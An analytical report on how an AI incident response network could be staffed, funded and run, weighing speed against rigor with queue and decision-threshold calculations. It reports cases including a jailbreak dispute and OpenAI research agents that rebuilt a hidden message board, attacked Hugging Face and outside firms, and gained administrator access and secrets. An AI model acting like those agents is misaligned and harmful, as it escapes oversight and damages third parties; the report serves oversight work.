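Only the NTSB can demand the evidence it needs. CERT/CC does without that power because it can usually obtain the software and test it. If a vendor denies a flaw, the centre can run the program, confirm the flaw and publish. It could not obtain a model that runs only on the developer's servers, or the logs of an internal test, in the same way. An AI centre with CERT/CC's freedom to publish but no right to evidence would often be unable to confirm findings worth publishing.

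CIRG has few formal constraints, but it can only review what somebody shows it. It had no right to see the weaknesses in working encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government. The companies also have their own interest in the timing of any publication. Anthropic states that both are still moving their systems to newer encryption and plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Their interest probably matches the public's here, since publishing the weaknesses early would expose everyone who has not yet moved.

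### How many people a round-the-clock desk needs

As an illustration, keeping one person at a desk for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each (168 ÷ 40), without allowing for absences. If holidays, illness and training reduce each person's year to 44 working weeks, the desk needs about five people (4.2 × 52 ÷ 44).

One person working alone can't easily retest a jailbreak while answering the phone, and has nobody to consult about a doubtful case at night. Putting two people on every shift requires a staff of ten. If each costs $200,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, the desk costs $2 million a year, excluding computing time. METR's inquiry at OpenAI alone used about $400,000 worth of computing time.

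Spreading the desk over three time zones would end night shifts but would not reduce the hours to cover. Having people on call at home is cheaper, since five people could each take one week in five. This works well if night calls are rare, but the person on call also has to work the next day, so it works badly if calls come every night.

Most of these people would be generalists. Suppose the network also wants a specialist on call in each of four fields, say biology, cybersecurity, model training and mental health. If nobody should be on call more than one week in six, it needs 24 specialists. A roster is attractive because they could keep their ordinary jobs, but their employers would have to accept that they might be away from work for days at short notice.

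### What a flood of weak reports does

Even a fully staffed desk can fall behind. The simplest model of a queue has one team that handles one report at a time, in order of arrival. Reports arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. If the team can clear 10 reports a day on average, the average time from a report's arrival to its completion is 1 ÷ (10 − arrivals per day), in days:

| Reports arriving per day | Average time to clear a report |
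|---|---|
| 4 | 4 hours |
| 8 | 12 hours |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 10 days |
| 10 or more | The backlog keeps growing |

The delay rises so steeply because the team cannot save unused time from quiet hours for busy ones. At 9.5 reports a day, it has spare capacity for only half a report a day, so a backlog from one busy morning can last a week or more.

Now suppose the team gets four genuine reports a day, and people start sending another 5.5 that are worthless but take just as long to check. The average time to clear a genuine report rises from four hours to two days. If one tired volunteer then cuts back slightly, so that the team can clear only 9.6 reports a day, the average rises from two days to ten.

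PHP's security team faces this kind of load. It closed about seven reports as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce for every flaw it published. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem beyond security, with repetitive questions, duplicate issues and a growing gap between the number of people who take part in projects and the number who feel responsible for them.

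There are several ways to shorten the wait without hiring anyone:

- **An automatic filter.** Suppose software removes 80 per cent of the worthless reports and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the genuine ones. Arrivals fall to 4.9 a day and the average time to under five hours. But the filter also discards one genuine report every five days, and that one could be the most serious of the month.
- **Urgent reports first.** If one report a day is urgent and the team always takes it next, it clears in about five hours on average, even with 9.5 arrivals a day. The others take 2.2 days instead of two. This is cheap, but somebody has to recognise an urgent report before investigating it, and senders soon learn to mark everything as urgent.
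- **A shared queue.** Two centres that each receive 9.5 reports a day take two days on average. If they share one queue, and either can handle any report, the average falls to about one day, because neither is idle while the other has a backlog.

The shared queue is a good argument for a network of AI centres, although the argument depends on any centre being able to test any company's model. The simple formula also doesn't account for reports of AI incidents arriving in clusters. A jailbreak that spreads on social media might bring 200 reports in an afternoon. Most would be duplicates, which are quick to close once somebody has recognised the first few.

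### Unpaid maintainers

The best evidence about unpaid technical experts comes from open-source maintainers, the people who look after software that anyone may use and change. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of business customers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024. Grams reports in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 44 per cent were unpaid but would have liked some money, and another 16 per cent were unpaid and did not want any. Only 12 per cent earned most or all of their income from maintaining projects.

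Sixty-one per cent of the unpaid maintainers were also the only maintainer of their project, compared with 26 per cent of the paid ones. It is unclear whether money brings in more maintainers. Grams points out that larger projects may find it easier to attract both money and maintainers.

According to heise online's *Many open source maintainers quit*, 22 per cent of the maintainers Tidelift surveyed had given up a project and another 38 per cent were considering it. About 48 per cent felt their work was undervalued. Heath's *Burnout in Open Source* describes how pressure builds when somebody shares a useful program, it becomes popular, and requests for fixes pile up on a person working in their free time. According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*, Heath drew on academic literature, 57 texts from the open-source community and interviews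 with seven developers. This evidence is enough to show how the pressure builds but not how common it is.

The funders of this research have an interest in its results. Tidelift's business is paying maintainers, and the software company Sentry funded Heath's study through a campaign that asks companies to pay maintainers too. Tidelift's own payments may also affect its samples. In at least one earlier survey, including its partners made unpaid work look rarer than it was. *About half of maintainers get paid nothing for their work* found that 46 per cent of respondents received nothing, but the share was 57 per cent without Tidelift's partners, who made up more than a quarter of the sample.

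A responder on an AI roster would work only until the emergency call-up ended, whereas the popular programs these maintainers look after need attention for years. The intake desk's work is much more like the maintainers', because reports never stop coming in.

### How somebody exploited an exhausted maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. For years Lasse Collin maintained it more or less alone. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, probably fake, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project".

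Jia Tan gradually gained the authority to publish new versions. One released in February 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux machines through their remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, investigated, and warned the public on 29 March. Most of the widely used versions of Linux had not yet adopted the affected release.

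Tidelift's chief executive, Donald Fischer, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was an attempt to "take advantage of an overworked volunteer maintainer". Fischer had a service to sell, but the messages on the mailing list support his description. Collin was tired, which made an offer of help hard to refuse.

An AI incident network would be a similar target. Its members would see working jailbreaks before anyone had blocked them, and perhaps details of how a developer's safeguards work. A long emergency would be the obvious time for an attacker to approach, because an exhausted team might accept a stranger's offer to take a few shifts. Vetting people beforehand helps, though Jia Tan spent more than two years building a good record and might have passed.

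A second safeguard is to have two people approve anything important, but this is difficult for teams of one. Grams notes that the developers of SLSA, a set of standards for protecting software from tampering, had to drop mandatory two-person review from version 1.0 because so many projects have a single maintainer. An AI network with only one expert on biological weapons would face the same problem whenever it had to decide who could see a dangerous prompt.

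### Volunteer cyber reserves

Some governments give volunteer experts a legal status and a chain of command. Estonia is the best-known example. After cyberattacks disrupted its government, banks and newspapers in 2007, it built a Cyber Unit within the Defence League, a national volunteer force, and gave the unit formal status in 2011. Its members keep their civilian jobs, train together and can help the authorities in a crisis. The Defence League has roughly 18,000 members, but most of them have nothing to do with computers, so the total is a poor guide to how many could investigate an attack.

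Michigan set up a Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013 and had about 100 volunteers five years later. At first they could act only if the governor declared an emergency, and for years that never happened. A 2017 law let them help local governments and other organisations without a declaration. An AI roster that can act only in a national emergency could also go unused, and its members would miss smaller incidents that would have been good practice.

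The European Union pays for its Cybersecurity Reserve, which consists of private security companies under contract to help with large incidents. In 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency received €36 million to run the reserve for three years. The companies can spend unneeded prepaid hours on preparation, such as testing systems for weaknesses. This is a sensible way to pay for standby time and would suit an AI network that needed drills in quiet months, but it also gives the companies a commercial interest in the threats they assess.

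### Stipends, release time, a paid core and rotation

Stipends are the simplest remedy. Paying the 24 specialists in the earlier example $10,000 each would cost $240,000 a year, which is small compared with the cost of a $2 million desk. The money could cover childcare or lost consulting income, and it would show that somebody valued their time.

There is some evidence that payment goes with better work. *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* reports that paid maintainers in Tidelift's 2024 survey were 55 per cent more likely than unpaid ones to adopt important security and maintenance practices. The article's examples show smaller differences:

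| Practice | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication | 76% | 68% |
| Automated analysis of the code | 75% | 59% |
| Fixes and advice for vulnerabilities | 70% | 54% |

The paid maintainers were only 12 to 30 per cent more likely to comply with these three practices, so the biggest gaps must be in other practices. The survey also does not establish that money caused the difference, since companies may prefer to pay for projects that are already well run. *O$$ Security* (2024), from the Atlantic Council think tank's Cyber Statecraft Initiative, examines whether funding improves security and reports finding no earlier large-scale study of the question.

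The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* cites two surveys in which contributors consistently ranked reasons such as making an impact, learning and creative work above pay. A modest stipend may therefore do little to motivate somebody who is short of time, and an expert in AI safety probably earns far more elsewhere than any stipend would provide.

**Release time** addresses that shortage. The employer agrees to let a person leave normal duties for, say, ten days a year and keep their salary, much as WHO's partner institutions do for outbreak missions. Tidelift's earlier survey suggests that few open-source maintainers have employers this generous, so a network shouldn't assume that release will happen informally. CIRG's members serve in a personal capacity, so no employer has publicly promised them time.

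Twenty-four specialists who each give ten days a year provide 240 days in total, about as much as one full-time employee works. A roster therefore adds a wide range of skills but little capacity. It could not easily have taken on METR's four-week inquiry at OpenAI.

For that reason, **a paid core with a volunteer roster** is the best of these arrangements for AI incidents. The core answers the phone, retests models, keeps the records and finds the right specialist. The specialists give short, well-defined answers and go back to their jobs. This arrangement costs more than the others and needs funding even in years with few incidents.

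**Rotation** protects staff in any of these arrangements, but only if there are enough of them. If two people resign from a group of six, the rest go from being on call one week in six to one week in four, which may lead to a third resignation. Handing over a case also takes time and loses detail. METR's team needed three visits to work out that a supposed phase name was actually an agent's name, and a new team each week might never have noticed the mistake. It makes more sense to rotate the night desk often and keep the same investigators on a case.

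### Disclosure and recusal

Experts can have conflicts of interest even when they are paid and rested. An employee of a model's developer may want to protect the company, and a rival's employee may want to damage it. An outside expert who will need access to the developer's models next year has a reason to soften criticism of the company.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. WHO's experience with its influenza advisers suggests that it should come at the start, before anyone suspects a secret. CIRG could have added a line about each member's interests to its November assessment. Vadim Lyubashevsky's work on the two standards was already public. The Stack had introduced him as a co-developer of the CRYSTALS algorithms, on which both standards are based, and IBM (2024) had announced that its researchers developed the algorithms with partners. But readers of the assessment had to know enough to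 look this up. Disclosure would have taken a few minutes, except for members whose clients insist on confidentiality, who would have to step aside or at least describe the type of client.

Disclosing a bias does not remove it and may encourage it. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers study a jar of coins and advise people who had seen it only briefly. Some advisers earned more if those people guessed too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Experts have less room to exaggerate when colleagues can check their calculations, so the result is more worrying when one person reads a secret report alone, as Katie Moussouris did in the Fable 5 dispute.

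Recusal goes further, and a stricter rule removes more experts. If only Lyubashevsky had stepped aside, CIRG would have had 20 members left. If the three members with business ties had also stepped aside, it would have had 17, which is still plenty.

A rule against judging one's own research would have been much more damaging. Anthropic's attack applies to some versions of the Ring-LWE problem, which Lyubashevsky and another member, Chris Peikert, introduced with Oded Regev in 2010. Few people are better placed than the two members to find a mistake in an attack on it, but they also have a reason to hope for one, since their reputations rest partly on the problem being hard.

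When WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer assesses whether something causes cancer, an expert with a conflict of interest may attend as an "invited specialist" and answer questions but may not draft the evaluation or vote on it. CIRG could have consulted Lyubashevsky in the same way. An AI developer's engineers could explain how their model works while other people decide whether the explanation is correct. The NTSB's party system divides the roles similarly. This compromise is useful, but it takes longer and requires at least some people without conflicts who can follow the discussion.

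Recusal is harder for small teams. If one of METR's three investigators at OpenAI had withdrawn, the inquiry would have lost a third of its people, and METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol tied the whole organisation to OpenAI. The EU's scientific panel avoids such cases by excluding anyone with ties to a developer. It can probably still find good specialists in law, security and public health, but people who have recently trained a leading model will be scarce, because nearly all of them work for a developer or have recently left one.

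### Pooled funding

Under pooled funding, several companies, governments or foundations pay into one fund, and an independent board spends it. No company can then reward or punish an investigator by changing a fee. If ten contributors funded the $2 million desk equally, each would pay $200,000, and losing one would cut the budget by 10 per cent. If one company paid half, everyone on the staff would know that its departure would close most of the night shifts.

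METR's inquiry is a less promising test of pooled funding, because METR took no fee and OpenAI contributed only credits. A fund could have bought those credits, but that would not have given METR any more transcripts, since OpenAI controlled the inquiry by holding the evidence and issuing the invitation. Pooled funding also can't easily replace a higher limit on how fast investigators may use a model, which only the model's provider can grant.

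It would do more for bodies that depend on one main sponsor, as the CVE catalogue did in April 2025. A wide membership isn't complete protection, however. Nearly every country belongs to WHO, but it still had to cut thousands of jobs after the United States left. The United States had supplied 18 per cent of its money, so even a rule limiting each contributor to a fifth of the budget would not have prevented that crisis.

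Companies that pay for a centre will also want influence over it. They may expect seats on its board and prefer a director who thinks most jailbreaks are minor. A compulsory levy would weaken their bargaining power but would require a law. Voluntary payments are quicker to arrange, and the board could at least publish how much each company pays.

### Fixed access terms

Developers and investigators could also agree on terms of access before an emergency, including which records the developer must keep, who may question its staff, whether investigators can run the model and which questions they may ask. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's investigation. An agreement would turn this request into a duty, provided it also defined which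 cases count as serious.

They would have changed the OpenAI inquiry more than disclosure, recusal or pooled funding would have. The investigators could have followed the agents' behaviour back to May and forward past 13 July. If the terms had covered the model itself, they might have run the research model on an isolated machine. OpenAI could not have made the next invitation depend on whether it liked the last report.

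In the forum discussion under METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter wanted companies to voluntarily grant access like the NTSB's, or else a law requiring it above a preset severity level. Another complained that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow.

Setting the severity level would be a problem because the developer usually has the evidence needed to assess it. If full access begins at level 4, a company has a strong reason to rate an incident level 3. An outside duty officer could set the provisional rating from a short list of facts that the company must supply.

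Fixed terms also leave fewer specialists available, because those given deeper access to a developer must stay away from its competitors for longer. If three inquiries overlapped, each took three specialists, and each specialist then avoided rival companies for six months, nine of the 24 people on the roster would be unavailable for most new cases. Developers could keep more specialists available by accepting confidentiality promises instead of a waiting period, but they would be trusting people who might later join a competitor.

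### Published redaction statements

Where OpenAI had redacted something from the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues worked with the company to agree on a description of what was removed. The statement at the top covered anything important on which they could not agree. This was a good use of limited power, because a company can then keep an important finding secret but cannot hide that it removed something.

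METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows the limits of such a statement. Readers know to be cautious but can't judge the missing evidence. A more useful statement would give the number of redactions, the reason for each and the conclusions that depend on them. This would take some extra negotiation, and too precise a description could reveal the redacted information.

Redaction statements usually leave out subtler influence, such as the effect of OpenAI's feedback on the tone of the Hugging Face report. The investigators could give an independent reviewer their draft from before the company commented, and the reviewer could report whether any conclusion had become weaker. That would require another qualified person with access to confidential material, and there are few such people.

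Companies should also document changes to their own descriptions of an incident. Dubach notes that OpenAI updated its description of the attack, for example to report that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Such updates are normal during an investigation. Dubach argues that making them silently would be a failure, and that a dated correction preserves what the company knew, what changed and why. Publishing one costs almost nothing and doesn't require an outside expert.

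## Speed against rigor

Even an investigator with good access has to decide how long to investigate before reporting anything, and officials have to decide whether to wait for the findings. This table counts days from the first signal known to have reached someone who could respond.

| Case | Day 0 | First outside expert view | First public statement | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 jailbreak | 11 June 2026: Amazon's chief executive tells US officials | Day 2 | Day 1 | Day 19 |
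| Attack on Hugging Face | 27 June 2026: OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | Day 60 (on site from day 32) | Day 19 from Hugging Face, day 24 from OpenAI | Day 60 |
| Lattice results | 16 November 2026: Anthropic briefs cryptographers | Day 14 | Day 14 | Day 14, for the papers themselves |
| SARS | 10 February 2003: rumours reach WHO | Day 32 | Day 1 (WHO's global alert came on day 30) | About day 65, when laboratories had found the cause |
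| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014: WHO reports the outbreak | Day 5 | Day 0 | More than 15 months |

For the two outbreaks, the expert column gives the day WHO's network sent people or the day they arrived. The figures also depend on which event counts as day 0. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before telling officials, so Anthropic had longer to look at it than the table shows. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the unauthorised message board in late May, and counting from then would add about a month to every figure in that row.

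### Errors of haste and errors of delay

Several early accounts of the Hugging Face attack were wrong. The first version of Hugging Face's post about it gave the impression that the agents had hacked Modal, a cloud company. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face "quietly updated" the post on 29 July to explain that Modal's own infrastructure was untouched and that a Modal customer had left an entry point unsecured.

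The reported number of attackers changed even more. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* described two agents. A month later, the paper's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) put the figure at about 700. The first figure probably came from a misreading of OpenAI's first statement, which named two models. One model can run as hundreds of agents at once.

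From the public evidence, the Fable 5 order also looks like an error of haste, because officials issued it before any outside expert had given an opinion. It was the most damaging of these errors, since customers lost access for more than two weeks.

OpenAI made the clearest error of delay. When its monitoring tool raised the alert on 27 June, on-call staff traced the activity to the message board and decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed. On 5 July, after an outage, staff opened a security incident. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which incidentally wiped the message board, then restarted the tests. The people leading that response did not know what the other team had seen in May. By 8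 July the agents had rebuilt the board, and the attack on outside companies began the next day.

A second delay came after Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July, and in the meantime the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

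OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. An alert does look more significant in hindsight than it did when staff had to judge it alongside all the others. Still, most of the mistakes made in haste were inaccurate descriptions that people could correct within weeks, whereas the delays at OpenAI and in West Africa in 2014 allowed the harm to grow.

### How likely is likely enough?

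A simple sum shows when to act on an uncertain report. Let p be the probability that the report is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of ignoring a real incident. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and ignoring the report has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The units don't matter, only the ratio of F to M. These invented costs are for two possible responses to a reported jailbreak:

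| Step | F | M | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reported prompts for a few days | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Withdraw the model from all customers | 60 | 40 | 60% |

A block is easy to reverse, so a false alarm does little harm. Withdrawing the model hurts many more people. M is also lower in the second row because the block is already in place by then, so withdrawal would prevent only the remaining harm.

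Now suppose that 5 per cent of reports like this one turn out to be real. A quick test detects 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the false ones. A second, independent test is equally good. Among 2,000 such reports, the numbers are:

| | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| After one positive test | 90 | 190 | 32% |
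| After two positive tests | 81 | 19 | 81% |

Even with a test this good, a report that tests positive is only 32 per cent likely to be real, because false reports are so much more common than real ones. Many people would expect 90 per cent. A 32 per cent chance is enough to justify the block but not the withdrawal, which needs the second positive result.

If the second test comes back negative, 9 real and 171 false reports remain, so the probability falls back to 5 per cent. The block no longer meets its threshold and should end. But if responders waited for two positive results, they would fail to withdraw the model in 19 of the 100 real cases.

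OpenAI's decision of 27 June looks poor by this rule. Pausing an internal test delays some research and affects no customers, so even a modest chance of a real escape would have justified a pause. The Fable 5 order was much closer to the second step, and officials issued it after one reported finding.

Officials may have had a much larger M in mind. If M were 5,940 instead of 40, the threshold for withdrawal would be 1 per cent, and a report that was 5 per cent likely to be real would justify withdrawal without any test. This reasoning is valid if the possible harm is that large. But officials who can choose M without explaining it can justify almost any order, so they should at least say what kind of harm they fear.

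### When the sum misleads

The second test raises the probability to 81 per cent only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If both tests use the same faulty grading software, the second may repeat the first one's false alarms, leaving the probability at 32 per cent. If the mistakes partly overlap, so that the second test catches 90 per cent of real cases but wrongly confirms half of the first test's false alarms, the probability is 46 per cent, which is too low to justify withdrawal. Withdrawal is justified only if the second test confirms fewer than about 28 per cent of those false alarms.

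Shared errors are easy to overlook when the second opinion comes from another person. Axios reported that at least five other companies called US officials around the time of Amazon's warning. If they had all heard about the same finding, their calls added very little to it. The same is true of the roughly 100 specialists on the other side of the dispute, who signed a letter without having read Amazon's report.

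The values of F and M are usually guesses as well. After one positive test, the block remains the right choice unless the true ratio of F to M is more than about four times the estimate. After two positive tests, withdrawal remains the right choice even if the estimate is off by a factor of nearly three. Those margins leave a fairly comfortable allowance for honest mistakes, but a developer has a reason to exaggerate F and a security agency has a reason to exaggerate M.

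Nobody has good figures for the starting probability either. If only 1 per cent of reports are real, one positive test raises the probability to 8 per cent and two raise it to 45 per cent. Even the block then needs two positive results, and withdrawal needs more. A response centre could estimate the rate by recording which of its reports turn out to be real.

### How accurate is a quick judgment?

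Medical researchers have studied the trade-off between speed and rigor by comparing rapid reviews with full ones. A systematic review tries to find and combine every relevant study, which often takes more than a year (Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues, 2016, *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews*). A rapid review takes shortcuts, such as searching one database or having one person instead of two select the studies.

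Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, simulated such shortcuts on 2,512 systematic reviews of health care published by Cochrane, covering 16,088 studies. They recalculated the main results as if the reviewers had searched only the database PubMed, left out older articles or small trials, or used only the largest trial. Searching only PubMed affected the results least, but still changed about a tenth of them by more than 20 per cent. The simulation applied each shortcut mechanically, so it can't show whether a skilled reviewer would have noticed that something was missing.

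*Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* tested human reviewers on three Cochrane reviews. For each review, three people independently screened the studies from a much shorter search. On the two cancer topics, all three would have reached the same conclusions as the full review, though with less certainty on one of them. On the third topic, in public health, only one reviewer would have, and the other two had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

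The wider evidence supports this but is limited. *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time*, which WHO commissioned, found nine studies that compared the conclusions of rapid and full reviews. The conclusions were generally similar, but major differences arose when the reviews used different sources. *What are the best methodologies for rapid reviews of the research evidence* found only two primary studies on the question, and neither had a strong enough design.

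These reviews summarise existing research, which responders to a new AI incident rarely have. The comparison still suggests that responders should ask narrow questions first. On the first day, it is better to ask whether a prompt still works on a particular version of a model than to ask how dangerous the model is.

Structured elicitation is closer to what a panel does in an emergency. Experts write down their own estimates, see one another's and discuss the differences, then revise their estimates in private. The organiser averages the revised estimates. Writing estimates down before the discussion keeps the most senior or most talkative person from setting everyone else's answer.

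Hannah Fraser and colleagues (2023) used a procedure of this kind, called repliCATS, to predict whether published findings in the social sciences would hold up when the studies were repeated. In a validation study it classified 84 per cent of the findings correctly. A triage desk faces a similar question when it judges whether a reported jailbreak will reproduce. If a panel misjudged 16 per cent of real reports and 16 per cent of false ones, its verdict that a report was real would raise the probability of that from 5 per cent to about 22 per cent, which would support a temporary block but not a withdrawal.

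Some experts are consistently better at making estimates than others. Roger Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi (2021) analysed about 530 experts who had answered 580 questions with known answers from their own fields. Giving more weight to those who had scored well produced estimates 65 per cent better than those produced by averaging everyone's best guesses. A response network could collect such scores during drills, when there is more time, and use them to weight experts' estimates in the next emergency.

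### Statements and measures that can change

If the probability changes after every test, a public statement should allow for that. CIRG called its assessment of the lattice attack "initial", limited its main finding to the present, and said which question it could not yet answer. If someone improves the attack, the group can revise one part of its judgment without retracting the rest.

OpenAI also published in stages. It labelled its 21 July statement "preliminary findings" and promised more. According to Fortune (2026), it described the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page report. The early statement helped defenders sooner, but a partial account can also mislead, as the story about two agents shows. One sentence saying that nobody had yet counted the agents might have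 prevented that story.

A numerical probability would often be more useful than "possible" or "likely". An official who hears that an incident is about 30 per cent likely to be real can compare that with the threshold for each available step. The experts should also say what the number refers to. They might be 95 per cent sure that a jailbreak works and only 20 per cent sure that it helps attackers do anything new. In June, Anthropic and the government agreed that a jailbreak worked but disagreed about whether it helped attackers do anything new.

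For anything as drastic as a withdrawal, someone other than the first tester should reproduce the finding, preferably with different tools and without seeing the first result. Rerunning the same script is a weak check because it repeats any errors in the script.

Emergency measures should have an expiry date. The officials who ordered the Fable 5 controls could have made them lapse after seven days unless a second laboratory confirmed that the jailbreak gave attackers something new. They would then have needed evidence to keep the controls in place. Instead, Anthropic had to negotiate to get them lifted. A justified measure could lapse because the second test is late, so officials should be able to renew it once with a written explanation.

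Small measures need a review date too. The classifier that Anthropic trained to block Amazon's technique stayed in place after the controls ended, even though it caused extra false alarms. Soghoian cites a newer, more serious case. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had shut down the AI companies' research on cryptography and had proposed that any further work require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at the findings. If the report is right, researchers need to know when the shutdown ends and what evidence would end it sooner.

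Hugging Face's unannounced edit of 29 July made its account more accurate, but readers of the earlier version would still have thought that Modal was hacked. Dubach notes that the same edit also softened a claim about the test's answer key. Soghoian handled updates to his post on the encryption weaknesses better, listing at the top what he added on 4 December and on 7 December so that returning readers can see what is new.

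### Hoaxes, panic and rumour

A centre known to act on a 10 per cent chance will attract false alarms, some from people who want to damage a competitor. But many hoaxes would probably do more to make a careful centre too slow than to make it act too hastily. With ten times as many false reports as in the earlier example, one positive test would raise the probability to only 4.5 per cent, and two would raise it to 30 per cent. The centre would then need two positive tests to justify even a temporary block. Somebody planning to use a real jailbreak might send hoaxes to cause that delay.

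A hoaxer could instead write reports designed to pass the quick test. The centre can make this harder by keeping its test prompts private and giving more weight to reporters who have been right before. If a hoax still succeeds, the damage is limited because the first step is only a short block.

The fear of panic has some support. CIRG's early link to its statement is one example, and *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) gives another. On 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency said that it was reviewing claims that somebody had broken RSA-2048, a common form of RSA encryption. The headline on Tangermann's article turned this into a warning that RSA "May Have Been Cracked". An agency can make a rumour more believable by saying that it is checking it.

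But saying little did not keep people calm either. The false claims about RSA spread even though the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had written that the result he had seen was "very significant" but did not concern RSA (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

On 2 December, US officials announced weaknesses in working encryption without naming the algorithms, which caused more trouble. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reported that the lack of detail had left an "information vacuum". People filled it with claims that RSA was completely broken, or that banks were days or weeks from being exposed.

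Soghoian lists the hints that experts offered in the meantime:

- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack by ordinary computers on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves.
- Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was "broken", and added that cryptographers use that word differently from most people.
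- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

Readers could not tell whether these were four separate pieces of evidence or several versions of one rumour. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will replace their encryption in a rush, which costs more than a planned change and can take important systems offline.

This is good evidence that official silence does not prevent alarm, but weaker evidence that officials should have named the algorithms. Somebody with an AI model used a hint to find the PHP2Shell flaw overnight, and Valsorda's inference shows how much a skilled reader can learn from routine guidance. When a name would help an attacker, officials can still say who has checked the finding, what users should do this week and when they will issue the next statement.
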